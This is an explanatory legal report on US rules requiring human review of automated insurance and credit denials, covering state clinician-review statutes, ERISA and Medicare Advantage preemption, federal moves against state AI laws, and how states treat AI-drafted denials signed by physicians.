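# Legal Requirements for Human Review of Automated Insurance and Credit Decisions

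## Automated decisions, denials and human review: the basic terms

Health plans, insurers and lenders in the United States use software to help decide whom to cover and whom to lend to, and sometimes the software makes the decision without a person. Federal and state laws limit this practice, mostly for denials. The limits differ by field. In much of health insurance, only a clinician may deny a treatment as medically unnecessary. A lender may let a computer deny a loan but must be ready to give the applicant the reasons.

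The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states, and 84% reported using AI or machine learning for some purpose, according to the health-policy research organization KFF's brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure for approving treatment in advance at 37%. Disputes over denials at insurers such as Cigna and UnitedHealth helped prompt the recent wave of state laws.

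### What the software does

The simplest tool is a fixed rule, a series of if-then statements that a person wrote, such as "if the patient has this diagnosis, approve that test." MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid (public health coverage for people with low incomes), counts such rules as automation alongside AI in its 2026 report to Congress, *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization*. The states and health plans that the commission interviewed used these rules more than any other kind of automation.

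A predictive model finds patterns in past cases and estimates the outcome of a new one, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Its quality depends on those past cases. Mello and colleagues warn that if an insurer trains a model on its past denials as if they were all correct, the model repeats any flaws in them.

A language model, the technology behind chatbots, produces text. A health plan might use one to condense a long medical file into a one-page summary for a reviewer. When used this way, the model does not make the decision, but the reviewer may rely largely on the summary to understand the case.

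An AI agent is a software system that carries out several steps towards a goal and can both advise and act, for example by updating a record or issuing a decision. An agent with access to a health plan's systems could open a request, fetch the patient's records, compare them with the coverage criteria and send the denial letter. It may use the same language model that writes summaries elsewhere in the company, but the company has given the agent permission to take these actions.

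For many legal purposes, that permission matters more than the technology. A law that allows only physicians to issue denials rules out both an AI agent and a thirty-year-old if-then program. Laws that regulate AI by name vary in which tools they cover. MACPAC found that the definitions in California, Illinois and Texas include fixed rules, while those in Arizona and Nebraska cover only AI-based tools.

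### A request for health coverage

Prior authorization is a health plan's decision, before treatment, on whether it will cover the treatment. It is one form of utilization review, in which a plan assesses, before, during or after care, whether the care is medically necessary. Plans use the standard of medical necessity to judge whether care is clinically appropriate for a particular patient and therefore covered. Medicaid's statute and regulations do not define the term, but MACPAC takes it to mean care that is reasonable and needed to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness or injury, and that falls within a covered benefit.

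Suppose a doctor wants an MRI scan of a patient's knee, and the patient's Medicaid plan requires prior authorization. The doctor's office sends a form and clinical notes. Software can fill in the form or draft the supporting letter. In one orthopedic surgery case study that MACPAC cites, generative AI cut the time to draft such a letter from one or two hours to ten minutes.

At the plan, software turns a faxed request into searchable text, extracts the diagnosis and routes the file to the right queue. It may then check points that need no medical judgement, such as whether the form is complete and whether the doctor belongs to the plan's network. A refusal on grounds like these is an administrative denial, and software sometimes issues one on its own. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically rejects incomplete requests and sends the provider the reason and instructions to resubmit.

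Software then addresses the medical question by comparing the notes with the plan's criteria, which might include a period of physiotherapy before any scan. If the notes meet the criteria, some plans let the software approve the scan immediately; vendors report a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases. If they don't, the software refers the file to a clinician, perhaps with a score, a summary or a recommendation. The states and plans that automate decisions consistently told MACPAC that their tools approve or refer requests and never issue an adverse decision. But the commission also found that states have little visibility into what plans' software does.

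The clinician can approve the scan, ask for more information or refuse. Some plans first offer a peer-to-peer review, in which the requesting doctor discusses the case with a doctor from the plan. No federal rule defines or requires this step, according to MACPAC's *Prior Authorization in Medicaid* (2024). *Medicaid* (2024), an audit of coverage decisions for children by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the five plans it examined reviewed a request a second time before denying it.

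An adverse determination is a health plan's decision to deny, reduce or end coverage on medical-necessity grounds, though the exact wording varies by statute. Because reductions count, a plan that approves six therapy sessions when the doctor asked for twelve has made an adverse determination, even if its letter reads like an approval.

Since January 2026, federal rules have required Medicaid plans and Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within Medicare, the programme mainly for people over 65) to decide standard requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Requests for prescription drugs have different deadlines. If a plan refuses a request, it must give the doctor a specific reason. The patient can appeal to the plan, and Medicaid patients can then take the case to a state hearing officer.

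An approval is provisional because the plan may reassess a course of treatment while it continues (concurrent review) or refuse payment after the care (retrospective review). Software can again sort, score and recommend at both points.

### A loan application

A loan application follows a similar route, but no clinician is involved. The main federal law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Regulation B, as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), supplies the details, and its definitions determine when the lender's duties begin.

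A lender can refuse credit, in the legal sense, before a customer formally applies. A customer who asks about car-loan rates has only made an inquiry. But if the lender evaluates her information, decides to decline and tells her so, it has treated the inquiry as an application and owes her a notice. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, gives the example of a lender that tells a consumer it cannot approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. The test is the same whether a loan officer or a chatbot gives the answer, so a lender's chatbot could refuse credit without anyone at the lender having planned it.

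If the customer applies, her application is complete once software has collected her credit report and whatever else the lender regularly considers. A credit scoring system then evaluates it. Regulation B describes such a system as one that works "mechanically" and determines, alone or together with other information, whether an applicant is creditworthy. The definition therefore includes systems in which a formula alone decides.

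The software may approve the loan, refuse it, make a counteroffer such as a smaller loan, or send a borderline case to an underwriter, the employee who assesses the risk. The lender must notify the customer of the decision within 30 days of receiving the completed application. If it refuses the loan, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the customer that she may request them. If she does not accept a counteroffer within 90 days, the lender must send her a refusal notice, unless the counteroffer letter already included one. Regulation B does not require a person to make or check any of these decisions.

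In credit law, adverse action means a refusal of credit on substantially the terms requested, or an unfavourable change to an existing account, with exceptions set by regulation. A lender does not take adverse action by saying that it does not offer the type of credit requested, or by closing an account that is currently in default. A lender that does take adverse action has a duty to notify and explain. The term is easy to confuse with adverse determination, a health-coverage term for a decision that often triggers a rule about who must decide.

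The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate federal law, also requires a notice when a refusal is based on a credit bureau's report. Ammermann (2013) notes in *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* that this law extends to insurance and employment. An insurer that turns down a driver because of her credit file must therefore give her a notice that includes the name of the bureau that supplied the report.

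### Four legal techniques

Lawmakers and regulators control these decisions in four main ways, and one decision can fall under several of them.

Where the law requires a human decision, a denial is lawful only if a qualified person makes or approves it before it takes effect. For example, an Arkansas plan may not refuse the knee scan as unnecessary until a physician licensed in Arkansas has determined that it is unnecessary. Some statutes instead prohibit using software output as the "sole basis" for a denial, but allow it to inform a human's decision. A reviewer may then read the software's recommendation and agree with it, but the phrase does not specify how much independent thought this requires.

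Under review on request, software may make the initial decision, and the affected person may then ask a human to reconsider it. For example, if a lender's model refuses a loan, the applicant has a right to have an employee review the decision. This protects only people who ask. Mello and colleagues write that few patients appeal health insurance denials, partly because they struggle to understand the denial letters. They cite a study of Medicare Advantage in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded at least in part. People presumably appeal their stronger cases, so the figure does not measure how many denials are wrong, but it suggests that many patients who would win never appeal.

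A duty to give specific reasons allows a firm to leave the decision to software but requires the firm to explain it. Under the U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statement of reasons is sufficient "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". For example, if a lender turns down an applicant because she recently changed jobs, it must tell her so, and can't just say that she didn't meet its standards.

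A duty to govern and document applies to the firm's whole system and requires written policies, testing, and records that a regulator can inspect. For example, a state insurance commissioner may ask an insurer for its validation and audit records on a model that helps settle claims. The NAIC set out such expectations in a model bulletin in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. The duty does not by itself entitle any customer to a human reviewer.

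### Why the rules attach to refusals

Arkansas Code's *Requests for prior authorization* (2017) sets different rules for approvals and denials. Any "qualified person" working for the reviewing company may approve a request, but only a physician with a current and unrestricted Arkansas licence may make an adverse determination. The provision does not mention software, but the law firm Holland & Knight, in its survey of state rules, *State AI Health Tracker* (2026), interprets it as preventing an insurer from using AI alone to deny a request. Illinois goes further for approvals and, according to the same survey, expressly lets an accredited automated process certify that care is necessary.

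Much of the reasoning concerns who bears the consequences of a mistake. A wrongful denial leaves the patient waiting or without care, while a wrongful approval makes the plan pay for something it did not have to cover, so the plan has a strong reason to catch that error itself. In Medicaid managed care, the state pays the plan a set amount per enrollee, and the plan can generally keep some or all of what it does not spend. GAO observes that this can create an incentive to deny necessary services. A rule that makes denials slower and more expensive counters that incentive, but placing the same burden on approvals would strengthen it.

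Health plans approve most prior-authorization requests, so Mello and colleagues consider the clearly allowable ones well suited to automation, which would give patients faster answers and clinicians more time for hard cases.

Credit law came to focus on refusals for different reasons. A 1976 Senate report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook, argued that requiring lenders to explain their decisions would discourage discrimination and show rejected applicants where their credit falls short. Applicants who receive the loan they asked for have less need of that protection or information.

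Rules that apply only to refusals don't address the harm that approvals can cause. A health plan can approve unsafe or pointless treatment, which plans use prior authorization partly to prevent, and a lender can approve a loan that the borrower cannot repay.

The more serious weakness is that software with no power to deny can still influence a denial. It selects which files reach a clinician and may prepare what the clinician reads. Mello and colleagues worry that an AI summary gives reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They would require insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary and a recommendation to deny. Few insurers would welcome this requirement, because preparing the file is one of the tasks where AI saves the most reading.

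### Rules older than the software

Most of this predates AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first covered only sex and marital status. The 1976 amendments added race, religion, age and other grounds, as well as the 30-day deadline and the duty to give specific reasons on request. The White House file on the bill, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), records complaints in Congress about the cost of written notices. The federal Office of Consumer Affairs replied that the extra cost would be negligible because virtually all of these lenders already had to send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The amendments also allowed lenders to use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided it did not count old age against an applicant. Congress was thus aware of mechanical scoring in 1976, and it required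 lenders to explain their decisions but did not require a human to make them.

Clinician review in health coverage also has a long history. According to Holland & Knight, a 1994 Alabama law required a physician either to review determinations of necessity or to approve the guidelines behind them, so a program applying approved guidelines might have complied. Arkansas's stricter rule comes from the Arkansas Code's *Prior Authorization Transparency Act* (2015), whose findings state that prior authorization "can place attempted cost savings ahead of optimal patient care". The American Medical Association's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, contains a nearly identical finding. Oklahoma and New Jersey passed acts under the model bill's title in 2024, with clinician-denial rules that do not mention AI. The shared language suggests that these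 rules grew out of doctors' long dispute with insurers over prior authorization and only later became rules about algorithms.

Recent statutes often build on that base. Nebraska's 2025 act, which also has the same title as the model bill, requires a physician or clinical peer to make every adverse determination and prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for one. Alabama passed another law on the subject in April 2026, and this one mentions AI by name. Anyone who searches state codes only for "artificial intelligence" will therefore miss many of the rules that stop software from denying care.

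## How to tell which law governs a decision

A statute that restricts denials does not necessarily bind every firm that issues them. Two people with cards from the same insurer can request the same scan and fall under different laws, because the insurer pays one person's claims with its own money and only processes the other's for an employer that pays them. The governing law depends on what the firm is deciding, who bears the financial risk, which regulator has authority, and whether federal law displaces state law, considered in that order.

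### The four questions

The first step is to identify the type of decision, because that determines which body of law applies. State clinician-review laws address adverse determinations, but KFF notes that they may not cover a refusal made because the plan excludes a kind of scan altogether. Refusing to sell car or life insurance falls under general state insurance law, and refusing a loan falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

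Who bears the financial risk matters mainly in health coverage. Center Forward (2025), a policy group, describes the two arrangements that employers use. In a fully insured plan, the employer buys coverage from an insurer, which takes the risk and designs the plan. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays claims from its own assets and usually hires a third-party administrator to run the network and handle the paperwork. That administrator is often an insurance company, so an insurer's name can appear on the member's card under either arrangement. The plan documents or the employer's benefits office can confirm which type of plan it is.

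State insurance departments supervise insurers, including the policies they sell to employers. The U.S. Department of Labor supervises private employers' plans. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and oversees the state agencies that run Medicaid. For a loan, the regulator depends on the lender. The federal banking agencies and the CFPB supervise banks, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has authority over many other lenders.

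When state law governs a decision, the firm must still work out which state's law applies. For insurance, it is usually the law of the state where the insurer issued the policy. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, instead covers decisions about Colorado residents, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

The last question is whether federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. In credit, it displaces fairly little. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act overrides only inconsistent state laws, and a state law that gives applicants more protection does not count as inconsistent. A national bank can also argue that federal banking law displaces state rules that significantly interfere with its powers. For most insurance outside health, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves regulation to the states unless Congress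 legislates specifically about insurance. Federal law displaces far more state law in health coverage.

### Employer plans and ERISA

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs the benefit plans of private employers. It overrides state laws that "relate to" those plans. An exception preserves state laws that regulate insurance, but another clause bars states from treating an employer's plan as an insurer.

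If a state reserves medical-necessity denials for physicians and an employer buys a policy there, the exception preserves the state's law because it regulates the insurer, so a physician must make the denial. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), which let Illinois require independent medical review of an HMO's denials even though the patient was covered through an employer. If the employer pays the claims itself, the state has no insurer to regulate and its law usually does not apply, even if the employer hires an insurance company to administer the plan. KFF writes that ERISA "would likely preempt" newer state AI laws that relate to claims review.

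ERISA replaces the state rule with a general standard that every plan must give a denied claim a "full and fair" review. The Labor Department's claims regulation spells out much of what this means on appeal. The reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision, or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. If the denial rested on medical judgement, the reviewer must also consult a health care professional with suitable training.

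None of these rules requires a clinician to make the first denial. A self-funded plan could plausibly let software issue it and have people review it only if the patient appeals, which is close to review on request. It is unclear whether that would be lawful. KFF points out that no guidance or updated regulation has yet interpreted "full and fair" for AI tools.

Patients in self-funded plans have some other protections. The Affordable Care Act lets people with private coverage appeal certain denials to a reviewer independent of the plan. ERISA also makes employers fiduciaries, who must act in enrollees' interest and monitor their vendors. The Labor Department relied partly on this fiduciary duty in a case over bulk automated denials. But according to KFF, enrollees who sued their employers for breaching it in connection with health plans have so far lost. Even a patient who wins a benefits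 claim generally recovers only the benefit, not damages for harm the delay caused.

The gap applies to most people with employer coverage. KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 71% of covered workers were in self-funded plans. The share was 25% at firms with 10 to 199 workers and 85% at larger firms. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025) had found an overall share of 67% a year earlier. Almost 157 million people under 65 have employer coverage, so if dependants are in self-funded plans at the same rate as workers, those plans cover about 110 million people under 65.

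That share only approximates how many workers are in plans beyond the reach of state law. It tends to be too high because the survey includes state and local government employers. ERISA does not cover their plans or most church plans, so a state can regulate these even when they are self-funded. Small firms' "level-funded" plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance against large claims, tend to make the share too low. About 38% of covered workers at small firms are in such plans. The law generally treats the plans as self-funded, but the 25% figure must leave many of them out, since it is smaller than 38%.

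### Oliva's proposal to regulate the software

*Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA* (forthcoming 2027), by law professor Jennifer Oliva, proposes that states get around ERISA by regulating coverage software as a product instead of regulating the health plan. States already regulate pharmacy practice and the software that medical providers use, and nobody seriously argues that ERISA displaces those rules because an employer's plan is a customer. Oliva thinks the same reasoning applies to coverage algorithms. Monahan (2026) reviews the article favourably in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*.

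Oliva's model Algorithm Validation Act borrows from federal regulation of high-risk medical devices. Vendors would have to validate an algorithm before any plan could use it, and monitoring would continue after release. They would also have to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and the act would include a right to sue. New state Algorithm Policy Offices would run the system because Oliva considers insurance commissioners poorly equipped to evaluate complex AI. The offices would employ staff such as data scientists, biostatisticians and civil rights lawyers. Oliva answers the objection that the act would stifle innovation by arguing that driving a clinically unsound algorithm off the market would be a success.

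The legal argument depends on whether a court would see such an act as a general product law or as a rule about how plans decide claims. Supreme Court precedent supports both readings. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the Court upheld an Arkansas law on what drug-benefit managers pay pharmacies, even though those managers work for self-funded plans. But in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), it stopped Vermont from making a self-funded plan's administrator report claims data, because reporting was a central part of running a plan. Deciding claims is even more central than reporting them, and a statute written only for coverage algorithms looks less general than the Arkansas pharmacy law.

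Oliva concedes that the doctrine is hard to predict and claims only that her route is easier to defend than the alternatives. If it failed for self-funded private plans, she argues, the act would still reach insured plans, Medicaid managed care, and government and church plans. That fallback would add less than it seems to, since many states already regulate denials by the insurers they supervise. The main gain would come from the self-funded market, where the legal risk is greatest. Unlike a clinician-review law, her remedy tests whether the software is sound and does not by itself require a person to review each denial.

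### Medicare Advantage has its own rule

Under the Medicare statute, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans supersede any state law or regulation with respect to those plans, except state licensing laws and laws on plan solvency. This preemption clause is separate from ERISA's, whose logic would suggest that state insurance law applies because a private insurer runs the plan and bears the risk.

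Before 2003, the Medicare Advantage preemption clause displaced state laws only if they conflicted with federal standards or set standards on a short list of subjects, including coverage determinations. Congress then replaced it with the present wording, which exempts only state laws on licensing and plan solvency. A state law on who may deny a scan concerns neither, so a Medicare Advantage plan has a strong argument that the law does not bind it. Courts have differed over whether the clause also displaces state law on subjects that no federal standard addresses. That dispute matters less here because federal rules require a health care professional to review these plans' medical-necessity denials.

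According to Monahan, Oliva includes Medicare Advantage in her list of plans that her act would reach even on a sceptical reading of ERISA. Winning the ERISA argument would not be enough to reach Medicare Advantage plans, because a state would also have to persuade a court that a rule for vendors is not a rule "with respect to" the plans that use their software.

### One denied scan under five payers

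Suppose an orthopaedic surgeon orders the same knee MRI for five patients in one state, and all five scans are denied as unnecessary. Under state law, only a physician may make such a denial.

| Patient's coverage | Who pays for care | Main regulator | Does the state physician rule apply? | Rules that govern the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-regulated plan | The insurer | State insurance department; also the Labor Department if a private employer sponsors the plan | Yes | State utilization-review law, plus federal rules on appeals |
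| Self-funded private employer plan | The employer | Labor Department | Usually not | ERISA's claims rules and the plan's own terms |
| Medicare Advantage | A private insurer, from federal payments and premiums | CMS | Almost certainly not | Federal Medicare Advantage rules |
| Traditional Medicare | The federal government | CMS, working through contractors | No | Federal Medicare coverage and claims rules |
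| Medicaid | The state and federal governments, often through a managed care plan | State Medicaid agency, under CMS oversight | Depends on the statute and the plan's contract | Federal Medicaid rules, state Medicaid rules and the contract |

The refusals may also come at different times. Traditional Medicare requires no prior authorization for most services, so that patient would probably have the scan first and learn of the refusal when Medicare denied the claim. CMS is changing this for selected services through WISeR, a six-state pilot in which AI companies help run prior authorization.

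The governing law is hardest to identify for Medicaid. Some states' insurance statutes cover Medicaid managed care plans and others exclude them, and a state can also set conditions in its contracts with the plans. KFF gives the example of a contract that requires a plan to disclose its use of AI. Someone reviewing a Medicaid denial therefore needs to check both the state's insurance statutes and the plan's contract.

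### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The preemption described so far comes from statutes that Congress passed years ago for other reasons. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also sought to displace state laws that specifically regulate AI. Congressional Republicans first tried and failed to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget law. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

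The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Justice Department announced the task force on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* lists the areas the order would leave to the states: child safety, data-centre infrastructure, states' own use of AI, and other topics to be determined. The list does not name health coverage or credit.

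As the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* explains, an executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but it cannot repeal a state statute. It also warns that the threat of a federal suit may push states to weaken their laws anyway. Still, states were increasingly regulating AI by June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

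The administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on 20 March 2026, recommends that Congress adopt a national standard that would preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. It includes nothing specific to health coverage, so it is unclear whether the standard would preempt a clinician-review law. A statute that names AI is more exposed to preemption than an older law like Arkansas's, which never mentions software and is hard to describe as an AI law.

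In the first lawsuit, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 over the state's 2024 AI Act, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. xAI brought six constitutional claims and argued that the law would force it to build Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice into its models, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The United States joined the suit on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups, yet exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. These arguments concern the anti-discrimination duties and would not easily apply to a rule that a physician must sign a denial.

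A magistrate judge paused enforcement of the Colorado AI Act on 27 April, with the agreement of all parties. He did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. His order protects conduct up to 14 days after the court decides xAI's planned motion for an injunction. xAI need not file that motion until 28 days after Colorado completes its implementing rules. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the pause as protecting xAI, but the order's wording does not limit the pause to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law at all in the meantime.

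Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a narrower one based on notices and human review on request. Many of xAI's claims are now moot, according to National Law Review. The pause on enforcement may still apply to the new law, though, because the order also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. The docket showed no injunction motion by mid-November. On a plain reading of the order, the new law could take effect on 1 January 2027 while the attorney general is still unable to enforce it.

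On 1 July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had repealed its law by then, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

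### Where federal legislation stands

As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that preempts state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft that would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and state rules for firms that use AI.

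A health plan that buys software to screen requests is a user rather than a developer, so on its face the bill would not affect laws requiring clinician review. An insurer that builds its own model could more plausibly be called a developer. Even then, a requirement that a physician make the decision is not a requirement about transparency, audits or incident reports.

Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that Democrats, who take control of the House in January, can't wait until 2028 to act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have a broader draft that would override state AI laws. If Congress passed a similar bill that didn't mention insurance,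 states could cite the McCarran-Ferguson Act to defend their insurance rules. For now, none of these proposals changes any entry in the table above.

### One national rule or state protection

Supporters of a single national rule argue that differing state laws raise compliance costs, especially for start-ups, and slow innovation. The complaint has some basis in prior authorization. MACPAC found that state definitions vary, so AI rules may cover a vendor's if-then program in Illinois but not the same program in Nebraska. A patient's protection also depends on where she lives and how her employer funds her health plan, neither of which affects her medical need.

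Defenders of state laws reply that little federal protection exists to replace them. KFF finds few federal standards specific to AI in claims review, and the National Health Law Program says states stepped in because no enforceable federal framework existed. It cites a national survey in which about 8–12% of health plans reported using AI to support denials. It also notes that Texas, Arizona and Maryland have restricted automated denials, which makes such restrictions hard to portray as partisan.

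ERISA is the best evidence that defenders of state laws have. Congress displaced state law for self-funded plans for the sake of uniformity, and half a century later those plans operate under a "full and fair" standard that nobody has interpreted for AI. Preempting the remaining state laws without writing a federal rule on denials would put everyone else with private coverage in a similar position. But ERISA also provides the strongest argument for a national rule, because only federal law can securely require a clinician to decide denials in self-funded plans, which cover 71% of insured workers. The administration's framework does not make this argument.

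## State laws that leave medical-necessity denials to clinicians

Roughly 30 states and the District of Columbia have laws that stop health plans from leaving medical-necessity denials to software. These laws bind only state-regulated plans, which excludes most self-funded ones. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a summary by a conference organizer for health plans, lists 13 states with laws on insurers' use of AI, seven of which passed them in 2026. Holland & Knight lists another 19 states and the District with older statutes that require a clinician to make or review denials but don't mention AI. Some of these statutes are narrow. Ohio's covers only appeals, Montana's only prescription drugs, and Florida's only health maintenance organizations.

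Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the recent laws all allow an insurer to use AI to assist but not as the sole basis for denying care. Several states went beyond this minimum, and the exact wording of each law determines how much an AI agent may do before a clinician takes over. Summaries often blur these differences in wording. For example, the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes California's act as banning software as the "sole means" of denial, but the act's own rule on denials is stricter and has no such qualifier.

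### California's SB 1120

California reserved medical-necessity denials for clinicians before it legislated about AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, kept that rule and added a subdivision on software. It amended two codes in parallel, one for health care service plans under the Department of Managed Health Care and one for health insurers under the Department of Insurance.

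Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. The new subdivision adds that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based, in whole or in part, on medical necessity. It covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", including simple if-then programs, and applies to reviews before, during and after treatment.

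The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. For the knee MRI, that means asking why the doctor wants the scan now, as well as whether the notes record enough physiotherapy. The act does not explicitly require the clinician to open the original records, so it is unclear whether reading an AI summary of the history would count as reviewing it.

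Automated approval is probably lawful in California. One sentence of the state's law, read alone, would prohibit it, because only clinicians may make "a determination of medical necessity", and approving the scan is also such a determination. But the sentence refers back to the older rule, which covers only denials and modifications, and another provision implies that ordinary plan personnel can approve requests. Washington's law expressly allows algorithms to approve requests.

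Eleven further conditions apply to a plan that uses software in utilization review. The software must base its output on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the doctor presented and other relevant records. It may not rely solely on a group dataset (data about other patients). For example, it could not recommend ending rehabilitation after three weeks merely because similar patients usually go home by then. Alabama left out the word "solely" and requires plans to certify that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset". Read literally, this would exclude every predictive model, since all of them learn from other patients' cases.

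California also requires that the software not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". No plan could guarantee that for a tool that influences medical coverage, and the act sets no achievable standard, such as reasonable care.

The plan must let state regulators inspect the software, periodically review the software's performance, and describe its use and oversight in written policies. It files those policies with the state and must give them to anyone who asks. When a plan denies, delays or modifies a request, its letter to the doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. An agent that prepares these letters therefore needs a real clinician's name for each one.

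A plan gets no extra time for human review. It must decide an ordinary request within five business days and an urgent one within 72 hours of receiving the information it needs.

### A denial that an agent drafts and a physician signs

Suppose an AI agent compares the knee MRI request with the plan's criteria, concludes that the patient has not had enough physiotherapy, and drafts a denial with reasons. A physician at the plan then reads and signs the draft. Most states would allow this if she also exercises some judgment of her own, though they differ in how much they require, and Texas may not allow it at all.

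Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) provides that an AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or modifying care on medical-necessity grounds. If a physician studies the file and agrees with the algorithm's draft denial, her judgement is a second basis and the denial is lawful. If she signs without reading anything, the plan could still argue that her agreement counts, the patient's lawyer would answer that she contributed nothing, and the phrase "sole basis" does not settle the dispute. This seldom matters, because another section requires a physician, or in some cases another clinician, to make every adverse determination on prior authorization. That section does not cover refusals to pay after treatment, for which the sole-basis clause is the act's only limit on software.

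The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* has a similar sole-basis clause and expressly lets AI do the initial review of a request. The act also requires a qualified clinician to make the decision, but only for requests from January 2027 onward. The sole-basis clause is therefore its only restriction on AI denials in the second half of 2026.

Arizona and Utah require more of the physician and do not limit the rule to software. An early version of Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) would have prohibited using AI to deny a claim on any ground that involves medical judgment. The enacted version instead requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually, exercise "independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. A recommendation from "any other source" could come from an if-then program or a vendor's nurse, although MACPAC classes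 Arizona's definitions as covering only AI-based tools. Utah adopted nearly the same wording for prior authorization, effective January 2027.

Under that standard, the physician may start from the agent's draft, provided she reaches her own view of the patient's case. Approving a list of drafts with one click would not meet Arizona's requirement, because she would not have reviewed each denial. As the statute is worded, she must also be the medical director, so another staff physician's signature is not enough.

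Colorado's rule best accommodates a denial that an AI agent drafts and a physician approves. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) bars a carrier from issuing a medical-necessity denial "solely on the output" of an AI system without "human review and approval" by a qualified professional. Someone must also review the plan's terms of coverage. A physician who reads the agent's draft and approves it appears to do what the act describes. The word "solely" may leave a gap, because a carrier could argue that a denial no longer rested solely on AI, and so needed no clinician, once a clerk had added a minor observation to the agent's output. That reading is hard to defend because the act's opening declaration states an aim of prohibiting automated denials "without qualified human review".

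According to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Georgia's SB 444 expressly lets AI participate in decisions. However, AI may not issue an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review in which a clinical peer takes part, and it may not supersede that peer's judgement. On this reading, the peer must take part in the review but does not necessarily make the decision. Holland & Knight reads the law more strictly, as requiring a licensed provider to review and approve the denial.

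California's ban on software denials does not rule out a denial letter drafted by an AI agent if a physician makes the decision to deny care. Her signature is valid if she considered the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. If she read only the agent's letter, she probably did not consider them. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires the same three considerations, although it bars AI only as the "sole means" of denial.

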